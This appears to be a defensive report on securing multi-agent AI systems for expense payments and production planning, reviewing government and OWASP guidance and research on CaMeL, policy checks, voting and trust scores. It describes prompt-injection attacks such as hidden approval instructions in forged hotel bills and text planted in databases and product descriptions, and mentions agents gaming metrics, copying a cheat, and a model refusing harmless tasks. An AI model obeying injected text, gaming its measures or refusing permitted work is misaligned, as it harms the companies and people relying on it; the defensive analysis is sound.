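An agent can commit its company to a deal that nobody at the company wanted. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, during which a manager lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company can't simply cancel, because the seller may already have set aside or shipped the goods. Its practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

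The agent can't pay compensation, so one or both companies must bear the loss. How they share it depends on their contract and the applicable law. Reid and colleagues note that negotiation between the companies, contractual disputes and court cases are all far slower than agents. They therefore treat liability as something to settle in the agreement in advance. For valuable deals, the agreement should also name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence and allow time for cancellation.

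The length of the cooling-off period can make a large difference to the loss from a mistaken order. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 5,000 custom castings but the company needs only 500. The supplier makes 1,000 a day at a cost of €6 each, and the company notices the error after three days. By then, the supplier has made 2,500 castings that nobody can use, at a cost of €15,000. A two-day cooling-off period before production would have reduced the surplus to 500 castings and the loss to €3,000. A three-day period would have avoided the loss, but it would delay every correct order by three days.

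An agreement could divide the €15,000 according to the cause. The buyer might pay if its agent misread the production schedule, and the supplier might pay if its agent obtained the order with a false claim. Blame is harder to assign if the buyer's agent ordered 50 "lots" and the buyer defines a lot as ten castings but the supplier defines it as 100, because each agent correctly followed its own company's definition. The companies could split such losses, or require the supplier to query any order several times larger than usual.

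Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents confirm the terms before a deal becomes binding. This protects the buyer only if a person or program checks the confirmed terms against what the buyer needs. Otherwise, the confirmation is a clear record that the buyer's agent agreed to 5,000 castings, which strengthens the supplier's claim for payment.

Mistakes in the travel provider's invoices are usually easier to correct than mistakes in orders for castings, because the castings supplier has already used the metal and the machine time. If the travel provider charges for a hotel night that never took place, the company may be able to deduct the amount from the next invoice.

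## What published security guidance covers

Published guidance on securing AI agents includes government documents, lists of common risks, and methods for finding the threats to a particular system. All of these mention interaction between agents, but much of their advice would apply equally to an agent working alone.

### Joint guidance from five countries

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with five other cyber agencies: CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a hypothetical scenario. The last column of the table shows the result of the one-agent test.

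| Risk category | Scenario | In the one-agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access, then changes contracts and approves payments | Remains |
| Design and configuration | A compromised scheduling component lets an attacker use a support agent's outdated permissions and move on to the billing and refund agents | Remains in part |
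| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs | Remains |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth, accept each other's invented results and choose a malicious tool that compromises another agent | Mostly disappears |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the error | Mostly disappears |

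Four of the five scenarios involve several agents, but only the structural and accountability scenarios depend on having more than one. In the procurement scenario, other agents have gradually come to trust the procurement agent's results. The attacker doesn't need that trust to get a payment approved, because the procurement agent can already approve payments. The trust could matter afterwards, if the other agents act on the altered contracts while the logs show only normal actions by a trusted agent.

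The agencies describe how such a compromise spreads. If agent A fully trusts agent B, anyone who controls B can affect A and others. They also warn that attackers can read, alter, replay or forge messages between agents. They recommend giving every agent its own identity, rejecting any agent that isn't on a register, controlling each handoff and making delegated permissions expire. They also recommend separating the agents that read information from those that act on it, much as the expense system separates intake from payment.

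The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they add a person only when the stakes are high. They don't ask for the approving agents to run on different models or examine different evidence. Without such differences, the agents would tend to miss many of the same false claims, so a second approval would add less protection than it seems to.

The agencies also recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection verify each other's identity, so that a company can later prove which agent sent a message. Mutual TLS isn't quite enough for this, because it leaves no signature on the message for an auditor to check. A company that expects disputes also needs its agents to sign their requests, which the agencies recommend elsewhere in the document.

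### What "low-risk" means for payments and orders

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out the payment agent, which handles money and bank details. It might also rule out the intake agent, since a taxi receipt can reveal a visit to a hospital.

The agencies probably intend low-risk tasks as a starting point for agents rather than a permanent limit. They advise companies to extend an agent's access in stages, and they explain how to protect high-impact actions with temporary credentials and human approval, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such actions. But a company whose first agents pay claims without human approval is ignoring the advice, even if it is only about where to start.

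The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they tell companies to classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the expense system, an agent could begin by filling in claim records, which a person can correct before the company pays. Another agent could recommend whether to approve a claim, while a person makes the decision and ordinary software pays it. In the production system, the planning agent could draft a schedule for a human planner to release.

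The risk of a task also depends on which other agents use the result. A demand forecast seems harmless when only a person reads it. If a purchasing agent orders steel as soon as the forecast changes, the forecasting agent is in effect placing orders, even though its permissions haven't changed. Classifying each agent separately would miss this risk, so a company has to classify the whole path from the forecast to the purchase order.

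Small payments can add up in the same way. Suppose a company treats payments of up to €50 as low-risk and lets its agents make them without approval. With 6,000 claims a day, an attacker who found a reliable way to get false claims paid could take up to €300,000 a day without exceeding the €50 limit. The company would also have to limit the daily total.

Having a person approve every payment would avoid this problem but be expensive. If a reviewer can properly check 120 claims a day, checking 6,000 claims in a day would take 50 reviewers, which would remove most of the reason for using agents. The agencies accept this loss of efficiency because they put containing risks first until security practices mature. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process is needed at all. For example, a company could replace meal receipts with a fixed daily allowance, so that its agents would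 encounter fewer forged receipts and hidden instructions.

### OWASP's Top 10 and its newer guides

OWASP (2025) compiled its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 contributors. The December 2025 list was still the current edition a year later. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

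If a single agent did all the work, only insecure communication between agents would disappear completely. Cascading failures and rogue agents would remain in part, since one agent can carry an error from step to step or misuse its own access. Interaction between agents also matters in entries whose names don't mention it. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) includes messages from other agents among the untrusted content that can hijack an agent's goal. A company could address insecure communication by encrypting and authenticating all its agents' messages and still have an approval agent that obeys an instruction another agent copied from a receipt.

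Trent also compares the OWASP list with the five-country government guidance and finds that they support the same themes, such as least privilege, human oversight and limiting the damage from a compromised agent. The main difference is that the OWASP list helps a company check a design for known risks, while the government guidance also addresses whether to give the task to agents at all.

Besides its agent list, OWASP has a Top 10 for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of this Top 10 in September, together with an Agent Control Standard. In *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026) reports that "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more permissions, functions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third place. The higher ranking puts more emphasis on what agents are allowed to do, but the risk applies equally to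 single agents and multi-agent systems.

The newest document for developers is OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, from 10 November 2026. It covers system design, identity and access, protection while agents are running, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and multi-agent systems. It follows the *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), which added technical recommendations to OWASP's list of threats. The expense scenarios come from that list, so a company that used them to find weaknesses could look in V2 for fixes.

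### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO is a method for finding threats to a particular system, so it takes a company more work to use than a ready-made list. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* because older methods don't cover interaction between agents well. One of these older methods is Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

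A company using MAESTRO first divides its system into seven layers and looks for threats in each. It then looks for attacks that cross layers, estimates how likely and harmful each threat is, and plans defences. The table applies the seven layers to one handoff in the expense system, the approval agent's message to the payment agent. The examples illustrate the kinds of threat that Huang lists.

| Layer | Possible threat to the handoff |
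|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A specially crafted document makes the model approve a false claim |
| 2. Data operations | Someone changes the amount in the claim record |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A compromised software library alters the message |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker gets from another program on the same server into the payment agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Someone falsifies the monitoring data so that the payment looks normal |
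| 6. Security and compliance | A forged record fools an agent that looks for fraud |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An impostor poses as the approval agent |

This helps a company consider risks outside the agents. An attack may also span several rows. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to put false data into an agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model.

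The layers are less helpful for an error that passes between agents that are working normally. Suppose the demand agent overestimates demand by 20% and the planning agent accepts the figure. The message comes from the right agent, nobody has changed it, and it doesn't cross between layers. Huang mentions that one agent's misaligned goals can spread to others, but the defences suggested for multi-agent systems are secure communication, mutual authentication and input validation. The first two would have no effect here, and input validation would help only if the inflated figure looked implausible. A company therefore also needs a simple record of which agents rely on which others, and for what.

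OWASP's April 2025 guide to multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO, and it has gaps of its own. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identify several:

- reasoning that breaks down between the agents that plan and those that carry out the plan
- agents that learn to satisfy a performance measure instead of its purpose
- unsafe escalation of permissions through delegation
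- covert coordination that nobody designed
- attacks that exploit the differences between agents in a mixed system

In the production system, the second gap could include a case in which the demand and planning agents both score well with a forecast that is set too low. No attacker is involved and every message is genuine, so a company that looks only for intruders would miss the problem.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

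In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure such gaps by scoring 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. They were responding to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. Their study dates from March 2026, so it doesn't include the five-country guidance or OWASP's November guide.

The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model look for threats to what each part described and explain why each threat differed from known risks to a single AI system without memory. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A specialist certified in AI agents by the chipmaker Nvidia reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. The final list groups 193 main threats into nine categories,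 including memory poisoning, trust exploitation and injection.

The researchers scored each framework on each threat using a three-point scale, and expected an average of at least 2. The least covered categories were non-determinism, averaging 1.231, and data leakage, at 1.340. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same input twice, so a company can't assume that a test result will hold next time. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

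OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for development and operation. The researchers state that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which seems to contradict OWASP's 65.3%. The two statements are compatible if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just below the expected 2. But a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, so the percentage would overstate coverage. If the lowest score counted as 0% and the highest as 100%, OWASP would get about 48%, and average coverage of non-determinism would be only about 12%.

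The list includes some realistic threats that are easy to overlook. One is a request that is approved automatically if nobody answers within a time limit. If the limit is two hours, an attacker could submit a claim on Friday evening and have the money before anyone returns on Monday. Another is an approval screen that describes the first agent's planned action but hides the payment a second agent will make.

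It also shows the limits of threat modelling with generative AI. Two entries describe nearly the same problem, in which accepting a suggestion on screen runs tools that the user can't see. Repeated entries give one weakness extra weight in the scores. In another entry, malicious software hijacks a keyboard shortcut to approve a request, which would work just as well with a single agent. Such entries appear partly because Nguyen and colleagues asked the model how each threat differed from those to a single system *without memory*. Threats to a single agent with tools and long-term memory would pass that test too, so many of the 193 threats may have little to do with interaction between agents.

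The reviewer could remove mistakes from the model's list but was less likely to notice what was missing. The scores measure whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works, so a long document that mentions every risk briefly could score higher than a short one whose advice prevents false payments. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding neglected topics than for choosing the best framework.

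### Whether the risks are new

Published guidance differs on whether companies face new risks or old access-control problems at greater speed. OWASP (2025) presents its Top 10 as a response to the "unique risks" of autonomous agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise companies to manage AI security within existing cyber security frameworks.

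The second view has much in its favour. Hardy's compiler overwrote a billing file because it used its authority for the wrong party, decades before anyone built a payment agent. The ServiceNow agents that copied a confidential ticket had the same basic problem. The best argument for this view is that old defences work. In the experiments with forged approvals, a policy check in ordinary code blocked unsafe actions even when an agent had approved them.

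On this view, the main change is speed. If a company discovers a false expense rule after one day, a clerk following it would have handled perhaps 120 claims, while the agents would have handled 6,000. The damage can be fifty times as great, but the remedy is still to correct the rule and restrict who can change it.

People who consider the risks new argue that older security methods rely on assumptions that no longer hold. According to Nguyen and colleagues, existing frameworks assume that software follows a predictable path, keeps no memory between tasks, stays within clear trust boundaries and is attacked in recognisable ways. A stronger version of the argument is that access control limits who may do what, but agents can cause harm using only the actions they are allowed to take. The four expense agents that paid a false travel advance all stayed within their permissions, and the coding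 agents that copied a teammate's cheat didn't break into anything.

Human clerks also believe forged letters and pick up bad habits from colleagues, and companies have long used audits and second signatures to limit the damage. But agents running on the same model may all accept the same forgery. If they do, a second agent's signature adds much less protection, and tighter permissions don't restore that protection.

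*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient. The agency has also drafted an addendum on agents to its general guidelines for securing AI systems, so it treats agent security as an extension of existing practice rather than a separate field.

The five-country guidance also supports both sides. The agencies want companies to use existing frameworks, but they warn that checking each component is not enough, because risks often emerge from interactions between components. To find these risks, they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how a system can cause harm even if every part works as designed. In the production system, an analyst would ask when placing a purchase order is unsafe. One unsafe case is an order placed in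 response to an earlier order that the sales agent mistook for customer demand. Every agent has a permission check in that case, and the analyst can find the problem only by following the loop from one order to the next.

Engineers developed this method for accidents in complex systems before companies used language-model agents. Harm from interacting parts is therefore new mainly to people who approach security through access control. The risk that many copies of one model share the same judgement has fewer precedents, and the guidance helps least with it.

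## Controls for expense and production systems

A company can prevent much of the harm in both example systems with ordinary software that checks the agents' actions. The software can block a payment that is too large, lacks a separate approval or goes to an unknown account, although it can't verify that a receipt is genuine. Both designs assume that any agent will eventually accept a false document or an injected instruction.

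### Policy checks outside the model

A company can put its rules in an agent's instructions, have another model judge each action, or check each action with ordinary program code. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested the first two methods. Without the rules, agents carried out forbidden actions in over 98% of the cases designed to provoke them. Adding the rules to the instructions sharply reduced violations. A model trained as a guard did better, but let about 8% of attacks through.

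That is a serious weakness if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) similarly reports that repeated, adaptive attacks almost always get past a model-based guard eventually, while a sound check in ordinary code lets through only what its rules allow.

The remaining risk is mostly manipulation within the rules, such as a forged £40 taxi receipt when the company reimburses fares of up to £60. The main drawback of enforcing rules in code is that the rules are incomplete, so the code blocks some legitimate actions that nobody anticipated. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on an agent's actions and the state of the database can raise the share of completed tasks, because they prevent errors that would make a task impossible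 to finish.

### Building the expense system

The company begins by removing free text from the handoffs between agents. The claim record has fields for the date, amount, currency, category code and the merchant's number in a register, but none for notes. Any explanation from an employee goes to a human reviewer, and no later agent reads it. An instruction hidden in a receipt can still mislead the intake agent, but the agent has no field to copy it into. Bitkom expects such formal exchanges to reduce the risk greatly but not remove it. A misled intake agent could still enter a false amount, for example. The register also delays some honest claims, because a person has to add each new merchant.

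A second agent that can only fill in fields should also read the receipt, to check the intake agent's figures. Ordinary code then compares the two sets of figures and sends any mismatch to a person. Using the approval agent for this check would be less safe, because it would read untrusted text while having the power to approve claims.

Each agent gets its own account in the company's systems. Through these accounts, the reading agents can fill in claim fields, the policy agent can record a pass or fail, and only the payment agent can call the payment software. If two agents shared an account, the software couldn't distinguish their actions.

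The payment software can enforce segregation of duties by paying a claim only if one account created the claim record, a different account approved it, and neither belongs to the claimant. The approval is a signed token for that claim and amount. The agents using these accounts may still make the same mistake, so the software also checks for independent evidence, such as a company card transaction or a trip in the booking system.

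The payment agent supplies only a claim number. The software takes the employee's bank details from the payroll master record, so no text in a receipt or message can redirect the money. Only a person may change that record, and only after confirming the change with the employee through contact details the company already had.

The software also limits how much the agents can pay without a person's approval. In this example, the limits are £500 per claim, £1,000 per employee for any day or trip, and £280,000 a day for the whole company. If the company normally pays £240,000 a day, an attacker who can reliably trick the agents could take about £40,000 on a normal day before automatic payments stop. A lower company limit would reduce that loss but delay honest claims on busy days. The software should hold claims above the daily limit until the next day rather than reject them, so that an attacker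 can't deny other employees their money by using up the limit.

A person must approve any claim above £500. Below that, ordinary code sends claims to a person if they show a sign of risk, such as a new merchant, recently changed bank details or no matching card transaction. The code also sends a random sample of the remaining claims for review, so that a fraudster can't rely on any type of claim escaping it. The agents don't set the level of risk, because an injected instruction could then make them rate a risky claim as routine.

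According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, human approval helps only after code has checked the request against policy, and it becomes less effective when reviewers tire from too many requests. A fixed daily limit on approval requests reduces what an attacker can gain by flooding reviewers. If two reviewers can each check 120 claims a day properly, they would receive at most 240, and the rest would stay unpaid until someone had time to check them. A flood of claims would then delay payments but wouldn't get false claims approved.

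The payment software and the database write the log, and the agents can't edit it. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so a changed entry would no longer match the hash in the next one. OWASP recommends cryptographic logs for this reason. An attacker who controlled the log server could recompute every hash, so the company sends the latest hash to a separate system each hour. Copies of the approval agent can't read each other's entries, which makes it harder for a shortcut to spread between them. Each night, ordinary code compares the log with the bank statement.

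### A forged hotel bill in the controlled system

The forged £1,900 hotel bill in the earlier example, for a trip that never took place, could also contain hidden text instructing the agent that reads it to mark the claim as approved.

1. The intake agent reads the bill. Even if it follows the hidden text, it can't approve the claim or write the instruction down. It passes on only the false date, merchant and amount.
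2. The second reading agent extracts the same figures, because the forgery is consistent. The policy agent finds that the company reimburses hotel bills and records a pass.
3. Ordinary code finds no matching trip in the booking system and an amount above £500, so it sends the claim to a person.
4. The reviewer asks the employee's manager, who knows of no trip, and rejects the claim.

If someone had set the £500 threshold to £5,000 by mistake, the claim would still have gone to a person because the booking check found no trip. If that check had also failed, the £1,000 limit per trip would have blocked automatic payment. That limit would also catch an employee who split the bill into four claims of £475 for the same trip.

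If the reviewer approves the claim by mistake, the £1,900 goes to the employee's registered account. The company has lost the money for now, but it knows who received it and which reviewer approved the claim. A monthly comparison of hotel costs with booked trips could still reveal the fraud.

A smaller fraud is harder to detect. If the employee adds a false £60 dinner to a hotel bill, the claim still matches a real trip, the amount is below every limit and both reading agents find the same total. If the employee paid with a personal card, the company has no transaction to compare with the bill. A reviewer who received the claim in the random sample would probably have to contact the hotel to discover the forgery.

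### Splitting work so that readers cannot act

An expense claim fits into a few fields, but other tasks, such as dealing with a supplier's email, need free text. A company can protect these tasks by splitting the work between a model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools and a second model that decides on actions without seeing the text.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this within a single agent. Suppose the purchasing agent has to find a delivery date in an email and enter it in the ERP system:

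1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the date and update the order.
2. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
3. When the plan needs the date, a second model without tools reads the email and returns it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the company's policies. For example, one policy might forbid sending confidential data to an address taken from an email.

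An instruction in the email could make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program. Schroeder de Witt reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with comparable task performance.

CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An instruction hidden in the database told the agents to email the data to an outside address. The supervisor's planning model never received this text, but the supervisor's program put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to the outside address to its plan.

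Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted text becoming trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. Anything derived from a tool's output must stay out of the instruction channel and travel in the second channel, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

Five models were tested on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks per design. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The table shows how much these defences reduced task completion.

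| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. Without those tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

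With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 20.6 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. The loss would probably be smaller for expense claims, which go through the same steps every time. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, a subagent that couldn't find the requested data sometimes returned figures for a different machine or period. The requesting agent carried on regardless. A production-planning agent could similarly receive last month's stock figures and plan with them.

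Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged as a tree, where each agent takes requests from only one other agent. It doesn't yet cover shared memory or loops, so it wouldn't fully protect the shared claim record or the loop from sales back to demand. It also can't detect false data, because a forged amount passes through the data channel like a genuine one.

These tests ran CaMeL without written policies. Such policies would block more actions, including some legitimate ones. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran 97 harmless tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 with policies switched on. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT, their extension of it, blocked 17 tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. A company that used such strict rules for payments would need people to handle the blocked cases.

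CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any step runs. For example, a company could require every route through the plan to include an approval before a payment. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. Such a rule confirms only that the plan includes a request for approval, so the payment software still has to check that the approval was granted.

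Defences also take time. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), harmless tasks took about 6 to 12 seconds on average with Progent, which applies written permission rules to tool calls. They took about 34 to 82 seconds with another defence, Drift. Neither delay matters for an expense claim that an employee expects to take days, but a minute could be too long for an agent that operates a conveyor belt.

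### Building the production system

The production system also gets structured fields and separate accounts, but it needs other controls because a false figure affects many orders instead of a single payment. The company first defines demand as orders with a customer's order number, so the sales agent can't count the company's own purchase orders as new demand. Only the planning agent may add a safety margin.

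Ordinary code compares each forecast with past demand for the product. If demand has always stayed within 25% of its average, the code holds any forecast outside that range. This would catch an agent that reads 10,500 as 105,000, but not a false increase of 20%.

To catch smaller errors, the code compares the forecast with confirmed orders and customers' deposits. It also compares the stock figures with scans at the warehouse door and regular counts of a few shelves. Two sources are independent only if the same error can't affect both, so two ERP reports that use the same stock table aren't independent.

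Before releasing the plan, the company tests it in a simulator like the one Korth and colleagues used. Simulation can't verify that customers want the goods, so the company runs each plan twice, once with the forecast and once with only confirmed orders. If the second run leaves a warehouse full of unsold pumps, the planner can see what a false forecast would cost.

The code also lets purchases rise by at most 10% per cycle. An attacker could get around this with repeated small increases, because four rises of 10% compound to 46%. A second limit therefore compares purchases with deliveries to customers over the past six months.

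These limits can cause shortages when demand really jumps. Suppose demand rises from 1,000 to 1,400 units per cycle and the company buys exactly what it needs. The 10% limit allows 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331 units in the next three cycles, so the company falls a total of 559 units behind unless a person raises the limit.

The company releases a plan in stages. It buys a quarter of the materials immediately and the rest over the following weeks, starting with materials it can return. It may lose some bulk discounts and pay for more deliveries, but it has time to discover an error before spending the whole budget.

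If a plan fails a check and nobody responds, the software falls back to the last plan that a person approved, adjusted to confirmed orders. Someone has to keep this fallback plan up to date, since an old plan may require a part that the supplier no longer makes. An attacker might also send absurd figures just to trigger the fallback, so it has to be good enough to run the factory for several days.

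The planning agent has no account on the machines. It writes order numbers, quantities and dates to a file, which an employee loads into the factory's control system. Each machine's own controller enforces safe temperatures and pressures for each material. The planning agent can read maintenance dates but can't change them, so it can't postpone a service when the schedule is full.

### A false demand figure in the controlled system

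Suppose real demand is 1,000 units and an attacker changes the forecast to 1,200. In the original system, the company orders materials for 1,452 units, 242 more than it would have without the attack. In the controlled system, only the planning agent adds a margin, of 10%, and the company's last order was for 1,100 units.

The forecast passes the plausibility check because it is within 25% of the average, but it fails the comparison with confirmed orders. Customers have ordered about as much as usual for this point in the month, which doesn't fit a rise of 20%. The code holds the plan, and a planner phones the largest customers.

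If the attacker also enters fake customer orders, this comparison fails. The planning agent adds its margin and schedules 1,320 units. The simulation doesn't stop the plan if the lines have enough capacity. The second run doesn't help because it also includes the fake orders. The limit on change then cuts the schedule to 1,210 units, which is still 110 more than the company needs.

Because of the staged release, the company buys only a quarter of this at first, including materials for about 28 extra units. If someone notices that the new customers haven't paid their deposits, the loss stops there. Otherwise, the company buys materials for all 110 extra units, still less than half the excess in the original system.

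These controls are weaker against missing information. If an attacker deletes a supplier's warning about a shortage, every figure still looks normal. The company could ask its most important suppliers to confirm deliveries every week, and could treat a missing confirmation as a warning.

### Whether agents should vote

OWASP recommends that several agents agree before a high-risk action, such as a large payment. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) examined 174,384 votes from 28 models on approve-or-reject decisions, such as whether a program was correct. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer brought almost no improvement, because the model usually repeated its mistakes.

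Even a very large panel can't remove errors that its members share. Li and Hai treat each agent's judgement as a mixture of a part common to all agents and an individual part. Voting averages out only the individual part. In their simplest model, the error rate of an unlimited number of agents is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is the probability that one agent is right, ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each agent is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

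Kohli found a similar limit in practice. In the main test, the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In two other tests, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Li and Hai show that a company should require more approval votes when a false approval would cost more. Setting the number this way reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and also accounting for correlation between votes brought the total reduction to about 16%.

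A stricter rule also stops more honest claims. Suppose three agents each wrongly reject 4% of honest claims, independently. If all three must approve, the system stops 11.5% of honest claims, or about 690 of 6,000 a day. Separate evidence, such as the booking record, would probably help more than a third agent that reads the same claim record.

### What trust scores assume

OWASP also recommends scoring how reliable each agent is. This works only if past results predict future ones and someone knows which past results were right. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes one method that gives each agent ten questions with known answers and squares its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right starts with a score of 0.64. A company could use old audited claims as questions, but it often never learns whether a new receipt was genuine.

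The problem is worse when agents debate. *MiniRep* (2026) explains that only the group's final answer is visible, so nobody can measure what each agent contributed. An attack may also produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable, in which case the scores don't fall.

An agent can also be trusted with risky tasks because of its good record on easy ones. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a system that scores agents separately for each skill but borrows evidence from related skills when an agent has little direct record. An attacker with a perfect record in one easy skill and none in another could win tasks that required the second. The gap between the best available agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. Refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no direct record limited the attack but didn't stop it. By the same reasoning,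 thousands of correct taxi claims are weak evidence that an agent can judge a £5,000 invoice.

*DynaTrust* (2026) addresses agents that behave well for a long time and then turn harmful. It gives each agent a trust score that rises slowly and collapses after one confirmed harmful action. But a payment agent can send the money before anyone confirms the harm. Nguyen and colleagues describe another way around trust scores, in which an attacker compromises a low-scoring agent and uses it to feed false data to a high-scoring one. The company should therefore use the scores to decide which agents to inspect, and use fixed limits to decide which payments go through.

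### What signatures protect

OWASP's advice on authentication would include signing messages, which has the same limits as the signed payment tokens. The signing key must be kept safe, and a genuine agent can still sign a false message, such as an inflated demand figure.

The same gap exists in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) found that these records remain valid when a purchase no longer matches what the user wanted. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) steered shopping agents with text in product descriptions. On the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, or their successor, the text made agents look up another user's payment details in 90% of trials and corrupted the shopping cart in 56%. When the text made a false claim about a product, such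 as that the cheaper version was discontinued, the agents chose a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence that stops agents from naming the user whose payment details they want, and checks that the payee, products and prices match what the seller displayed. These checks blocked the first two attacks without any false alarms. They can't detect the false claim about a discontinued product, because the agent buys a real product at the displayed price. If the user hasn't set a budget, the defence asks for confirmation before the agent buys the more expensive product.

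A supplier could use the same trick on a purchasing agent. The order would have a valid signature, the right payee and the listed price, so the company could discover the lie only by asking the manufacturer or comparing the offer with another supplier's.

### Recovery after an error

Some errors will get through, so a company should plan how to stop and correct them. A person needs to be able to halt payments or orders, and no agent should be able to reverse that halt. The company should then suspend the accounts of the affected agents and any subagents they created. OWASP recommends isolating a compromised agent together with its messages and memory, and watching for blocked agents that return under a new identity.

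Finding the decisions affected by a false rule can take longer than stopping the agents. Suppose a false expense rule gets into the agents' memory and the company discovers it seven days later, after the agents have handled 42,000 claims. One reviewer would need 350 days to check them all. If the log shows which rule each decision relied on, ordinary code can pick out the claims that used the false one. If 420 claims used it, the reviewer would need three and a half days.

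The company can restore the agents' memory from a copy saved before the false rule appeared, which OWASP also recommends. It then has to re-enter the genuine changes made since, such as a new mileage rate, and correct the claim records, because an agent that reads an old approval there could learn the false rule again. When the agents restart, a person approves every payment until the results look normal.

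In production, the company switches to the fallback plan, cancels orders that haven't shipped and calculates a new forecast from customers' orders. The limit on change can delay the correction. If a false forecast has raised purchases to 1,452 units and the right number is 1,100, purchases must fall by 24%. Code that limits cuts to 10% per cycle would keep the company buying too much for two more cycles. A person must therefore be able to override the limit during recovery, with a second person's approval.

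### Exposures, controls and remaining weaknesses

| Exposure | Expense control | Production control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
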